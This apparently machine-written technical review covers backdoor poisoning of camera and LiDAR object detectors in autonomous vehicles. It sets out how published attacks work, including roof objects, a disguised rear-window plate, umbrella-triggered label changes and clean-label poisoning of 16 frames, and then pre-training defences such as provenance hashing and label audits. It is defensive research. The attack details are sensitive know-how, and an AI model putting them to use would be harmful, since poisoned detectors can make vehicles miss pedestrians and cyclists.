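# Detecting and neutralising backdoor triggers in camera and LiDAR perception for autonomous vehicles

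## Backdoors in camera and LiDAR perception

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger. In an autonomous vehicle, the model at risk is the object detector, a neural network that takes camera images, LiDAR scans or both and returns a list of nearby road users. A backdoored detector does well in ordinary tests because they contain no trigger. On the road, a sticker on a rear window or an object on a roof can make it miss a car, report a pedestrian as something else, or get a vehicle's size wrong.

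Attackers usually insert backdoors through the training data. Detectors need large labelled datasets and a lot of computing power, and Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *BadDet* that users who lack them tend to hand training to third parties. Others train on public datasets, which an attacker can modify and release again. An attacker who alters a small share of those frames does not need access to the vehicle's software.

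### From the sensors to a list of boxes

A camera frame is a rectangular grid of pixels, each holding three colour values. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses, times the reflections, and records the position (x, y, z) and strength of each one in a list called a point cloud. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) puts a typical scan at about 100,000 points and notes that a camera delivers roughly ten times as many measurements. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with a newer roof-mounted sensor that has 128 laser channels, returns about 4.6 million points a second and reaches 250 m. The sensor points 104 of its channels into a band of about ten degrees around the horizon, where other road users are.

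Even so, distant objects return few points. The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart, so an object twice as far away catches about half as many beams vertically and half as many samples horizontally, or roughly a quarter of the points. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many beams from an 80-beam roadside unit would hit a car if the unit were mounted 1.5 m above the road, about the height of a car roof: 43 at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and only 10 at 80 m. At 80 m, neighbouring beams are about 14 cm apart, so an object 30 cm tall catches two of them, compared with eight or nine at 20 m. Narrow objects return even fewer points. With a 128-beam unit, a bicycle at 20 m returned about as many points as a car at 40 m.

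Researchers usually test LiDAR backdoors on datasets from sparser sensors, with 64 beams for KITTI and 32 for nuScenes. In *MDT3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) counted an average of 253 points on a labelled car in KITTI and 108 in nuScenes. For pedestrians, the averages were 155 and 12. The number of points on a trigger also depends on its size and distance, which limits how small it can be and how far away it can work.

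Networks built for images take a filled grid as input, but a point cloud is an unordered list of points with large gaps between them. Point-based detectors work directly on this list, computing a feature vector for each point (a row of numbers describing the point and its neighbours) and proposing boxes from those vectors. Voxel-based detectors first divide space into small 3D cells called voxels. *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the voxel-based approach as the most widely adopted in driving.

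Zhou and Tuzel's voxel design, for example, divides the space around the vehicle into cells. For detecting cars, each cell is 0.4 m high and 0.2 m along each horizontal side, which makes about 1.4 million cells, more than 90% of them empty. The software keeps at most 35 randomly chosen points per cell, adds each point's offset from the cell's average position, and passes the points through a small network. It then takes the largest value in each feature channel across the cell's points, which gives one vector per cell. 3D convolutions then combine neighbouring cells.

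Pillar-based detectors divide space into vertical columns without splitting them by height. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) used columns 0.16 m square, about 97% of them empty in a KITTI scan. It arranged the column vectors into a "pseudo-image" seen from above, which ordinary 2D convolutions can process. The detector ran at 62 scans a second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet.

Taking the largest value per channel can help a backdoor trigger, because a few unusual points can determine a cell's description even when ordinary points outnumber them. The cap on points per cell can weaken a trigger, because random sampling may discard some of its points.

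Most detectors generate thousands of candidate boxes from the encoded image or point cloud, each with a class and a confidence score. A camera box is defined by four coordinates, and a LiDAR box by seven numbers that give its centre, length, width, height and heading. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes together, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. Non-maximum suppression then deletes any candidate that overlaps heavily with a more confident one. The output is a set of (box, class, confidence) triples whose size varies with the scene. Vehicles with both sensors may combine the data inside one model, which is called fusion.

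### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Take an image x, a trigger image t and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The stamped image is

x′ = m·t + (1 − m)·x

The trigger replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. At m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120, which is much harder to spot than a full replacement. A point cloud has no pixels to blend, so the attacker appends the trigger's points to the scan, as Parsons and Li (2026) do in *MIRAGE*. Alternatively, the attacker leaves a real object in the scene for the sensor to record.

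The victim then trains as usual. Training minimises a penalty summed over clean and poisoned samples, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write in this form:

Σ<sub>clean</sub> L(f(x), y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> L(f(x′), y′)

Here f is the detector, y the true list of boxes, y′ the list paired with the poisoned frame, and L a penalty for wrong classes and badly placed boxes. The training procedure does not mark which sum a frame belongs to, but the trigger reliably separates the two groups. The network can therefore make both sums small by learning the trigger as an exception, which hardly reduces accuracy on clean frames.

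The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. Chan and colleagues count images, but one can also count labelled objects, which can give a different rate. If every image contains ten cars and the attacker alters one car in each, the attacker has poisoned 100% of the images but 10% of the cars.

The detector's learned behaviour depends on y′. To cause a misclassification, the attacker leaves the box in place and changes its class. Chan and colleagues describe a regional version, with a trigger in the corner of each affected object, and a global version, in which a single trigger in the corner of the image changes the class of every object in view. To make an object disappear, the attacker deletes its box from the label. To make the detector report a nonexistent object, the attacker adds a box around the trigger. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving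 car braking for a phantom person on a highway.

The fourth effect is a resized box. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) produces it by shrinking or enlarging the box in the label. Planning software that receives a box half as long as the car will treat the space occupied by the rest of the car as free road.

These are all dirty-label attacks, meaning they falsify labels. A clean-label attack changes only the scene and leaves every annotation correct, so the network has to learn the link between trigger and error indirectly. Parsons and Li, for instance, put the trigger on correctly labelled cars until the network treats it as a sign of a car, then attach it to a pedestrian. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made detectors miss real objects and report nonexistent ones in everyday photographs without changing any annotations, with a success rate above 92% at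 a poisoning rate of 5%.

Researchers disagree about how realistic dirty-label attacks are. Parsons and Li argue that an attacker will rarely be able to edit labels, because companies that annotate their own recordings control the process tightly, and those that use outside annotations check them for labels that don't match the data. Chan et al. and Chaturvedi et al. assume an attacker who releases a whole modified dataset, labels included, for others to download. A firm that records and labels all its own data therefore faces mainly clean-label attacks, while one that trains on downloaded data must also expect false labels.

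Adversarial patches and sensor spoofing can cause the same failures on the road as backdoors, but without altering the training data. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to exploit existing weaknesses in a detector trained on clean data. A spoofing attack feeds the sensor false signals, for example by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR to create points where no object stands. Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that spoofing requires synchronised hardware and a line of sight at the moment of the attack, while a backdoor trigger can be a passive object such as a painted plate. Screening training data does not stop patches or spoofing, but filtering incoming sensor data might help against both.

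Data screening can also miss backdoors that attackers insert by editing the weights of a finished model. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such tampering may leave no trace in the training data.

### Metrics and datasets

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area (or volume, in 3D) that two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together. A detection counts as correct if the class matches and the IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence cut-off step by step traces a curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over all classes.

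Attack success rate (ASR) measures how effective a backdoor is. For detection, Abbasi and colleagues define it as the fraction of triggered inputs that produce the misbehaviour the attacker wants, though definitions vary. For attacks that resize bounding boxes, Chaturvedi and colleagues report how much the boxes shrink.

A detector can have a high mean average precision (mAP) and still contain a backdoor, even when the test images contain the trigger. Chan and colleagues note that losing one class barely lowers a mean taken over many. If the lost class had an average precision of 80, mAP falls by 4 points with 20 classes and by 1 point with 80 classes. A defender who wants to know whether the detector misses pedestrians has to check the average precision for pedestrians.

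Four datasets recur in this literature:

- KITTI pairs camera images with 64-beam LiDAR scans from Germany. Researchers commonly split its 7,481 labelled frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation.
- nuScenes covers streets in the United States and Singapore with cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR, and has about 40,000 labelled frames and 1.4 million 3D boxes.
- COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object.
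- PASCAL VOC, usually just VOC, is an older and smaller photograph collection with 20 classes.

COCO and VOC are the standard datasets for testing camera backdoors, but they contain no LiDAR data and most of their images are unrelated to driving, so a good result on them still needs to be repeated on road scenes.

### Where a defender can act

A detector passes through several hands before it reaches the road, and what a defender can examine changes along the way.

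| Stage | What the defender can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw images and scans, and their origin | Labels, and how a model will respond |
| Labelling | Each scene together with its boxes | Triggers on correctly labelled objects |
| Training | All frames and labels, the loss on each sample, the network's internal features | Which frames carry a trigger |
| Acceptance | The finished model's outputs, sometimes its weights, and a few clean frames | Usually the training data, and always the trigger |
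| Driving | The current sensor input and the boxes it produces | The training data, and often the model's internals |

A company that builds its own detector can defend against backdoors at every stage. A buyer can do so only at acceptance and during driving, with access that depends on the supplier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, assume a buyer who has a small clean sample, the class frequencies of the training data and the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression, but not the model's weights. For the driving stage, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, assume a defender who can only submit an image and read the boxes that come back.

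Defences used on the road must also be fast and rarely raise false alarms. Zeng and colleagues object to methods that only flag and discard suspicious inputs, because the vehicle needs a continuous view of its surroundings. The objection is reasonable for a trigger fixed to the car in front, which may stay in view for many consecutive frames. An alarm could still be useful if the vehicle has a safe fallback, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

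### Why defences for image classifiers do not transfer directly

Much of the work on backdoor defence began with image classifiers, which return one label per image. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reusing this work for object detectors to the single-label assumption. In trigger inversion, for example, the defender of a classifier searches, class by class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class, and an abnormally small pattern suggests a backdoor. With a detector, the defender must also work out which object changes and where the trigger sits relative to it. A disappearance attack leaves the object with no class, and an attack that resizes a box leaves its class correct, so a test that checks only labels will miss the resizing.

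Runtime checks have a similar problem. With a classifier, the defender can perturb the input and check whether the single label changes suspiciously. A detector returns a different set of boxes for each perturbed copy, so the defender has to match the boxes before comparing them, and faint or distant objects appear and disappear between copies even without a trigger. Feature analysis is also harder because one poisoned car may share a frame with a dozen clean ones, and a summary of the whole frame can hide it.

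Purification, which alters the input to destroy a possible trigger, does more damage in object detection than in classification because a detector must locate each object's edges as well as label it. Zeng and colleagues blurred COCO photographs before passing them to a backdoored YOLO detector. The blur cut mAP from 78.3% to 42.8%, and 34.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

The gap is wider for point clouds. Zhou and Tuzel note that early point-cloud networks trained on inputs of about 1,000 points. Many point-cloud defences still take a single isolated object as input. Deleting a dozen stray points barely changes such an object, but in nuScenes it could remove every point on an average pedestrian.

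## Known attacks: trigger size, placement and number of poisoned frames

Published attacks on driving sensors violate three assumptions behind many backdoor defences, namely that the trigger is small, that it stays in one place, and that poisoned samples carry false labels. One LiDAR trigger is about 2 m across, some camera triggers work almost anywhere in the image, and several attacks leave the labels of real objects correct. The number of frames an attacker needs ranges from 16 LiDAR scans to tens of thousands of photographs.

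### Roof objects and rear-window plates

A LiDAR trigger has to catch enough laser beams for the network to learn it. Early attackers therefore used large triggers, according to *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues put objects on car roofs to make the detector miss the cars. They used spheres in their simulations on KITTI and suggest everyday items, such as a cargo bag or a cardboard box, as triggers.

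With 14% of the training frames poisoned, a sphere of 0.2 m radius hid 71% of the cars that carried it. Spheres of 0.3 m and 0.4 m radius hid 85% and 92%. Zhang and colleagues had calculated the best spot on the roof beforehand, but the same spheres still hid 53%, 60% and 74% of the cars when placed at random spots on the roof. On clean scans, the backdoored detector found at most 7 percentage points fewer objects than a clean one.

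The attacker in this study contributes scans to a shared training set and knows the detector's architecture, but cannot see the other data or control training. A poisoning rate of 14% means about 520 poisoned scans added to 3,187 clean ones, so the attack suits a contributor who supplies a large part of the data.

In the basic version, the attacker deletes the boxes of the cars that carry the trigger. Zhang and colleagues concede that a reviewer would easily notice a car without a box. Their stealthier version leaves every real car and its box unchanged. The attacker instead adds clusters of points that do not look like cars to a person but produce features similar to a car's inside the network, and attaches the trigger to those clusters. The clusters correctly have no boxes because they are not cars, so a reviewer who compares boxes with real cars will find no errors.

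BadLiDet, which Li, Wen and colleagues published in 2023, uses small perturbations of the raw point cloud as its trigger instead of a recognisable object. Parsons and Li say it works against several detectors and does not depend on a particular trigger shape. Chaturvedi and colleagues object that its sparse points become unreliable when the angle or distance changes.

Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack, MOBA, uses a flat plate of 8 × 12 inches (about 20 × 30 cm) on the rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. Seen from behind, the plate covers about an eighth of the area of Zhang and colleagues' largest sphere. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained three LiDAR detectors on KITTI with 15% of the frames (about 560 scans) poisoned, and shrank the bounding boxes of the affected cars. They then tested the detectors on roughly 500 real recordings of a car carrying the plate. The attack success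 rate was 94% on VoxelNet and SECOND and 90% on PointPillars.

These numbers are hard to compare with those from other studies because ASR here measures how much the boxes shrink, while Zhang and colleagues count missed cars. Chaturvedi and colleagues also report ASRs of 40–50% for BadLiDet and 34–43% for Zhang and colleagues' attack, but they rebuilt both attacks with their own plate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a large ball on a roof, or BadLiDet's original perturbations, would work on a real sensor.

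The physical evidence for the plate itself is stronger. The attack success rate (ASR) was 89–96% from three viewing directions, 100% at close and far range, and 80% at medium range. Limiting the attacker's share of the data was only partly effective as a defence. On VoxelNet, ASR was still 70% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the frames, or about 190 scans.

### Sixteen frames with correct labels

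Parsons and Li needed far fewer frames for their clean-label attack, MIRAGE. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 KITTI training frames (0.5%) by adding the trigger to one correctly labelled car in each. PointPillars then reported 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists carrying the trigger as cars. With a random sphere of the same size and point count, the figure was 42%.

Most of the remaining pedestrians and cyclists vanished from the output. In total, the detector lost 99% of pedestrians and cyclists with the optimised trigger and 100% with the random sphere. Optimising the trigger made a false car more likely but did not make the detector lose more people. Much of the loss may be due simply to the 1,000 points that the trigger adds at the position of a pedestrian or cyclist, who returns far fewer points than a car. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned detector would have settled this, but the study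 did not do so.

Parsons and Li also tried 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger radius and point density. Misclassification was low up to a radius of 0.9 m and jumped at 1.0 m, which is a cluster 2 m across. Smaller triggers were still harmful, because they mostly made pedestrians and cyclists disappear instead of turning them into cars. In most of the 360 combinations, the detector lost more than 80% of pedestrians and cyclists. Parsons and Li also sketch a device they present as physically buildable, which is meant to cause disappearance and is only about 0.4 m across. Disappearance is arguably the worse failure, because planning software will at least try to avoid a cyclist misclassified as a car.

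The 73% figure also depends on lenient scoring. Parsons and Li counted any false car with a confidence of at least 0.1 within 3 m of the trigger, and a stricter cut-off would exclude many of these boxes. The attack was weaker on SECOND, a voxel-based detector, even with 10% of the frames poisoned, a larger trigger and a 5 m tolerance. It turned 47.5% of the targets into cars, compared with 56.5% for the random sphere. At a confidence cut-off of 0.5, these figures fell to 25.5% and 8% respectively.

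All of these tests were digital, with a single training run for each setting. The attack needs little data, which is the more worrying result for a defender. A LiDAR running at ten scans a second records 16 frames in less than two seconds, although a network would probably learn less from 16 nearly identical scans than from 16 different scenes.

### Patches and mugs in camera images

The camera attacks by Chan and colleagues use a visible patch as the trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested them on COCO photographs in *BadDet+* and found that the regional misclassification attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on three detectors. The attack also lowered mAP on clean images by 2 to 4 points, a drop that a buyer could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

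A clean-label camera attack did much worse in the same tests. Cheng and colleagues, who developed it, had reported success rates above 92%, but Dunnett and colleagues measured 32–38% for making objects disappear and 55–80% for a variant. A single published success rate is therefore only a rough guide for defenders, especially when the test images and detectors differ from those used on the vehicle.

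The success of a simple patch trigger depends heavily on its position and size. Liu and colleagues trained detectors with a 50 × 50 pixel patch in the top-left corner of a 640 × 640 image, covering 0.6% of the area. With the patch in that corner, the attack succeeded 85–100% of the time, depending on its goal. When they slid the patch across the whole image, the average fell to 21%. In a separate test with a patch in a fixed corner, shrinking it from 50 to 10 pixels cut success from 87% to below 10%. On the road, a sticker on the car in front constantly changes position and size in the image, so a backdoor trained this way would often fail.

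Liu and colleagues propose DETOUR, an attack that largely removes this weakness. They photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at varying positions and sizes. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with a 50-pixel mug and 87% with a 70-pixel one, averaged over positions across the image. Average clean mAP fell by about 2 points.

The attacker has to control the whole training process, though, and poison 30% of the images to cause misclassification or 70% to cause disappearance. That is roughly 35,000 or 83,000 of COCO's 118,000 training images. A supplier of finished models can do this, but not someone who contributes a few files to a dataset. Liu and colleagues tested the attack only on everyday photographs with the mug pasted in, so its performance in front of a moving camera is unknown.

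### Cones and umbrellas

Some triggers are ordinary parts of a scene. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked lane-detection models, which output lane lines instead of boxes. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together beside the lane boundary, one standing and one lying down. They measured success by the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one.

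Poisoning 20 of 3,626 training images (0.6%) turned the predicted direction by 16–25° on four models. Unpoisoned models were off by at most about 3° on the same images. Over 10 m, a 20° error moves a vehicle about 3.5 m sideways, roughly the width of a lane. Poisoning 100 images instead of 20 added only a few degrees, so a defender gains little by reducing the poisoned share of the training images from 3% to 1%.

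In the first version, the attacker draws false lane lines on the poisoned images. The second version exploits software that shrinks images before training. At full size, a poisoned image shows a normal road with correct lane lines and no cones. After shrinking, it shows the cones and a road that bends the other way, so the lines no longer match the road. The predicted direction was off by 21–35°. The attacker has to know or guess which resizing function the developer uses, but only a few are common. A reviewer can see the problem only by looking at the images at the size the network receives.

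Han and colleagues also tested the attack on two real vehicles. In one run, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into roadside trees. They report no success rates for these tests, which show that the attack can work outdoors but not how often.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a spatial relation as the trigger, a person standing under an umbrella, instead of an added object. The attacker changes only the labels, either deleting the person's box or relabelling the person as a stop sign. This requires access only to the annotations, which a contractor might have. Zhao and colleagues altered the labels of 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%. Below about 0.9%, the attack became unreliable.

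They then filmed people with umbrellas in nine phone videos, in different light and at distances of up to 17 m. The average success rate was about 99% in the six videos where the umbrella stayed in position, and 95–98% in the three where people moved it around. These are good results for a physical test, although none of the videos was filmed from a moving car. The backdoor also activated wrongly when the umbrella was slightly out of position, in an average of 0.5–4% of the frames without a valid trigger.

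Because the trigger occurs naturally, ordinary test data probably contains it too. If umbrellas are as common in COCO's validation set as in its training set, about 75 of the 5,000 validation images should activate the backdoor. Yet overall mAP fell by less than one point. A defender who measured accuracy separately for people with umbrellas could find the problem without knowing about the attack, but it is hard to decide in advance which of many such situations to test.

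### Which assumptions fail

The table lists the main attacks by what a defender would need to detect. It includes the fixed patch as a baseline because it fits all three common assumptions.

| Attack | Sensor | Trigger size and place | Poisoning rate | Labels changed? | Physical test? | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LiDAR | Sphere 0.4–0.8 m across on a car roof | 14% of frames | Boxes deleted, or real boxes left correct in the stealthier version | Yes | The trigger is a few stray points; in the stealthier version, labels are false |
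| BadLiDet | LiDAR | Small perturbations with no set shape | 15% of frames when rebuilt | Yes | Only when rebuilt with MOBA's plate | The trigger is a recognisable object |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues (MOBA) | LiDAR | 20 × 30 cm plate on a rear window | 5–15% of frames | Boxes resized or deleted | Yes, about 500 recordings | An attack changes the object's class |
| Parsons and Li (MIRAGE) | LiDAR | About 2 m across, centred on the target | 0.5% of frames | No | No | The trigger is small and labels are false |
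| Fixed patch, tested by Liu and colleagues | Camera | 50 × 50 pixels in one corner | 30% or 70% of images | Yes | No | None of the three |
| Liu and colleagues (DETOUR) | Camera | Mug of 50–70 pixels, anywhere | 30% or 70% of images | Yes | No | The trigger stays in one place |
| Han and colleagues | Camera | Two traffic cones beside the lane | 0.6–2.8% of images in the first version | Yes, or apparently correct in the second version | Yes, on two vehicles, without rates | The trigger looks out of place; reviewers see what the network sees |
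| Zhao and colleagues (CIS-BA) | Camera | A person's position under an umbrella | 1.5% of images | Yes, and nothing else | Yes, nine phone videos | The trigger is a visual pattern |

Defences that delete isolated points or search for the smallest pattern that causes an error depend most on the assumption that the trigger is small. A dense cluster of 1,000 points is not isolated, and the relation between a person and an umbrella cannot be pasted into an image as a pattern. MOBA's plate is small, but it lies almost flat against the car and stands out mainly because it reflects the laser strongly, so a filter that uses only the positions of points may miss it.

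A defence that looks for triggers only at a fixed position will miss DETOUR and has trouble with any trigger attached to a vehicle. An object on a car's roof stays in the same place relative to the car but appears at a different place in each scan. Defenders therefore need to search around each object as well as at fixed coordinates in the frame.

Checking labels should work best against CIS-BA, MOBA and the basic version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, all of which leave many missing or distorted boxes. It offers no direct protection against MIRAGE or the fake vehicle clusters, because the boxes around real objects are correct.

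Which attacks to prioritise depends on where the data and the model come from. A company that outsources only its annotation should start with CIS-BA, because that attack requires only label access. A company that accepts scans from outside contributors should plan for roof objects and plates, and one that buys finished models should plan for triggers that work anywhere in the image. Even a company that records and labels everything itself cannot rule out that someone will place an object along its recording route. MIRAGE is the closest match to that threat, although nobody has yet shown that it works with a real object and sensor.

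## Checking scenes and labels before training

Before training, a defender can trace where each frame came from, compare its bounding boxes with the scene, and search for the trigger. None of these checks needs a model trained on the suspect data, so a backdoor cannot influence their results.

### Tracing where each frame came from

A provenance record lists which vehicle recorded a frame, when and where, who labelled it, and who changed it afterwards. To make the record hard to forge, a developer computes a cryptographic hash of every image, scan and label file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered even slightly. The developer signs the list of hashes for each version of the dataset so that anyone can later confirm that the files match that version.

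Hashes work well against an attacker who modifies a public dataset and re-releases it. If the original publisher has issued a signed list of hashes, the defender can see exactly which files differ. Hashing images and labels separately also helps. In CIS-BA, the umbrella attack, every image would match the original and only the altered label files would differ.

A hash cannot reveal anything that went wrong before it was computed. If a contractor's first delivery contains a false bounding box, the developer signs it. A trigger that physically stood in the street causes the same problem. Parsons and Li point out that such a trigger enters the data in public space, outside the part of the process that developers think needs protection. Nobody has tampered with the recording vehicle, the annotators are honest, and every entry in the record is true. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues,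 2025) describes a military version, in which an adversary attaches patches to buildings or vehicles that the defender is likely to record.

Once someone finds a poisoned frame, the defender can still use the record to pull all the other frames from the same street or contractor, and search a few drives instead of the whole dataset.

### Comparing labels with an independent detector

In a label audit, the defender runs a trusted detector over the suspect frames and compares its boxes with the labels. A detected object without a label may mean that someone deleted its box, and a poor overlap may mean that someone moved or shrank the box. People then check the disagreements. The detector must be trained on other data, because one trained on the poisoned frames could learn to ignore cars with the trigger, such as a ball on the roof, and its output would then agree with the false labels.

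In principle, an audit can expose every dirty-label attack described so far. In practice, this is difficult because unpoisoned datasets also contain many errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four datasets, with at least 11 judging the class of each object. In KITTI they found 22,710 objects without a box, compared with 39,597 labelled ones. Many of the objects without a box were small or lay in regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, 961 had no box, 2,174 had a badly placed one and 479 had the wrong class.

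Those 961 missing boxes are spread over 7,481 frames, so a training set half that size would be missing about 480. The basic roof-object attack by Zhang and colleagues poisons about 520 scans. If it deletes one box in each, it roughly doubles the number of large objects without a box. A defender who knows the normal error rate should notice the increase.

CIS-BA is harder to spot by counting missing boxes. COCO's 5,000 validation images lack boxes for 2,685 large, clear objects. At the same rate, its training images would be missing about 63,000 boxes, while the attack deletes boxes in only 1,779 images. The version that relabels people as stop signs should stand out more, because wrong classes are rare in COCO and honest annotators are unlikely to make that mistake hundreds of times. Defenders should therefore count errors by type and by annotator as well as in total.

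Penquitt and colleagues also measured how well automatic audits find real errors. The simplest method did best. It runs Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, keeps the boxes that match no label, and ranks them by confidence. On KITTI, 57% of the flagged boxes were real label errors, and the audit found 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised methods did worse on both datasets, although such methods had done well in tests with artificial errors. These figures cover objects of all sizes. A car close enough to carry a visible trigger should be easier to find than a distant pedestrian, so an audit may do better against deleted boxes than the averages suggest.

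Ranking by confidence worked badly on LiDAR data. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *LMD*, reviewed 100 unmatched boxes from a nuScenes detector under each of three rankings. Only 6 of the 100 most confident boxes pointed to real label errors, compared with 3 in a random sample. They then trained a small second model to predict how well each box would overlap a correct label, using 90 properties of the box such as the number of LiDAR points inside it and their reflected intensity. When they ranked the boxes by that prediction, 43 of the top 100 pointed to real errors. The second model needs some correctly labelled frames for training.

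Recordings several seconds long offer more evidence, because a real object usually appears in consecutive frames. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that a LiDAR detector tracked consistently but that commercial annotators had left without a box. Their software learned typical box volumes and speeds from existing labels and used them to rank the candidates. They found missing objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset, and 69% of the top ten candidates per scene were real errors. In one 15-second scene from their own data, which they fully checked, the software found 18 of 24 missing objects. It also found a nearby motorcycle that their in-house auditors had overlooked.

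All these tests used accidental errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) comes closer to an attack by deliberately adding false labels to KITTI and to nuImages, a set of driving photographs. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then checked the suspicious boxes. It detected wrong classes well but checked box positions poorly until the researchers fine-tuned it.

Resized boxes, as in MOBA, can pass an audit that counts any overlap of at least 0.5 as a match. If an attacker cuts a box to 60% of the car's length, it still has an IoU of 0.6 with the true box, so auditors should compare length, width and height separately. Position is a weaker clue because boxes can also be misplaced without an attack. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 ms per scan, while the label gives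 the box's position at a single moment. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves up to 2 m in that time. For a car 4 m long, a 2 m shift lowers the IoU to 0.33, even though the box's length is correct.

Clean-label poison such as MIRAGE passes the audit because it has no false labels. The stealthier roof-object attack is a partial exception, because an independent detector might report a car at one of its fake vehicle clusters, where the labels have none. A reviewer would then see no car and dismiss the case as a false alarm. Reviewers can catch this attack only if they are also told to report strange objects.

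### Searching for the trigger itself

An attacker who pastes the same patch into hundreds of images leaves nearly identical blocks of pixels. Software can find these blocks by comparing small crops across the dataset, but it can also match harmless repeats such as road signs and company logos. The mug used as a trigger in DETOUR appears at many angles and sizes, so it produces few exact repeats.

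In LiDAR scans, a defender can compare the number of points in each box with the normal number for that class and distance. MIRAGE adds about four times as many points as an average KITTI car has, so this check should work well against the digital version of the attack. It is less promising against a real object, which can only reflect laser beams that would otherwise have hit something behind it. The buildable device that Parsons and Li sketch has just 30 reflectors.

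Digitally added points may also lie between the fixed angles of the sensor's beams, where no real point could be. An attacker can avoid this mistake by simulating the sensor.

Reflected intensity might also reveal a trigger. Parsons and Li propose chrome balls or retroreflective film as a physical trigger, either of which would saturate the sensor's intensity reading. They consider a filter that flags compact groups of saturated points on cars, but argue that it would raise too many false alarms because retroreflective traffic signs also saturate the sensor throughout KITTI. They did not test this or any other defence.

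The argument is weaker for a filter that checks only inside car bounding boxes, since most signs stand elsewhere. Number plates and rear reflectors would still cause false alarms, and only measuring on real scans can show how many. A more specific filter could check for bright points in places where a car normally has none, such as the rear window, which is where MOBA's plate hangs. Intensity screening might miss the digital version of MIRAGE altogether, because Parsons and Li gave its points random intensities in the upper half of the scale instead of saturating them.

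For camera images, Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, which looks for patches without using labels or the detector. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs should reconstruct an unfamiliar pattern badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on COCO photographs.
2. Reconstruct a small set of clean images from the defender's own field, and average the error over every 25 × 25 pixel square.
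3. Fit a normal distribution to these averages.
4. Reconstruct each suspect image, take its worst square, and flag the image if that error lies far in the upper tail of the distribution.

The test images were 320 × 320 pixels, and half of them had a 25 × 25 pixel patch at a random position. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on VOC and 0.941 on a small set of military and civilian vehicles. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. For the vehicle set, 99 clean images were enough to fit the distribution, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

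The results depend heavily on patch size. With 25-pixel squares, AUROC fell to 0.53 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.50 for a 10-pixel patch, which is no better than guessing. Using 15-pixel squares raised AUROC for the 15-pixel patch to 0.83, but a defender does not know the trigger's size in advance. Driving images make detection harder because, if software shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 320 pixels wide, a trigger must be 150 pixels wide in the original to remain 25 pixels wide.

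A picture of a banana was also harder to detect than a checkerboard, which suggests that traffic cones or a person under an umbrella would be even harder. Liezenga and colleagues used only digital patches and no driving dataset. They did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so it is unknown whether the filtering would have stopped a backdoor.

### How many flagged frames are poisoned

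Test sets in which half the images are poisoned make a screen look more useful than it will be in practice. If r is the poisoning rate, c the share of poisoned frames that the screen catches and f the share of clean frames it wrongly flags, then the poisoned share of all flagged frames is

r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose a screen flags 90% of poisoned frames and 5% of clean ones. The table shows the results for a training set of 3,260 frames, the size used for MIRAGE.

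| | 16 poisoned frames (0.5%) | 489 poisoned frames (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned frames flagged | 14 | 440 |
| Clean frames flagged | 162 | 139 |
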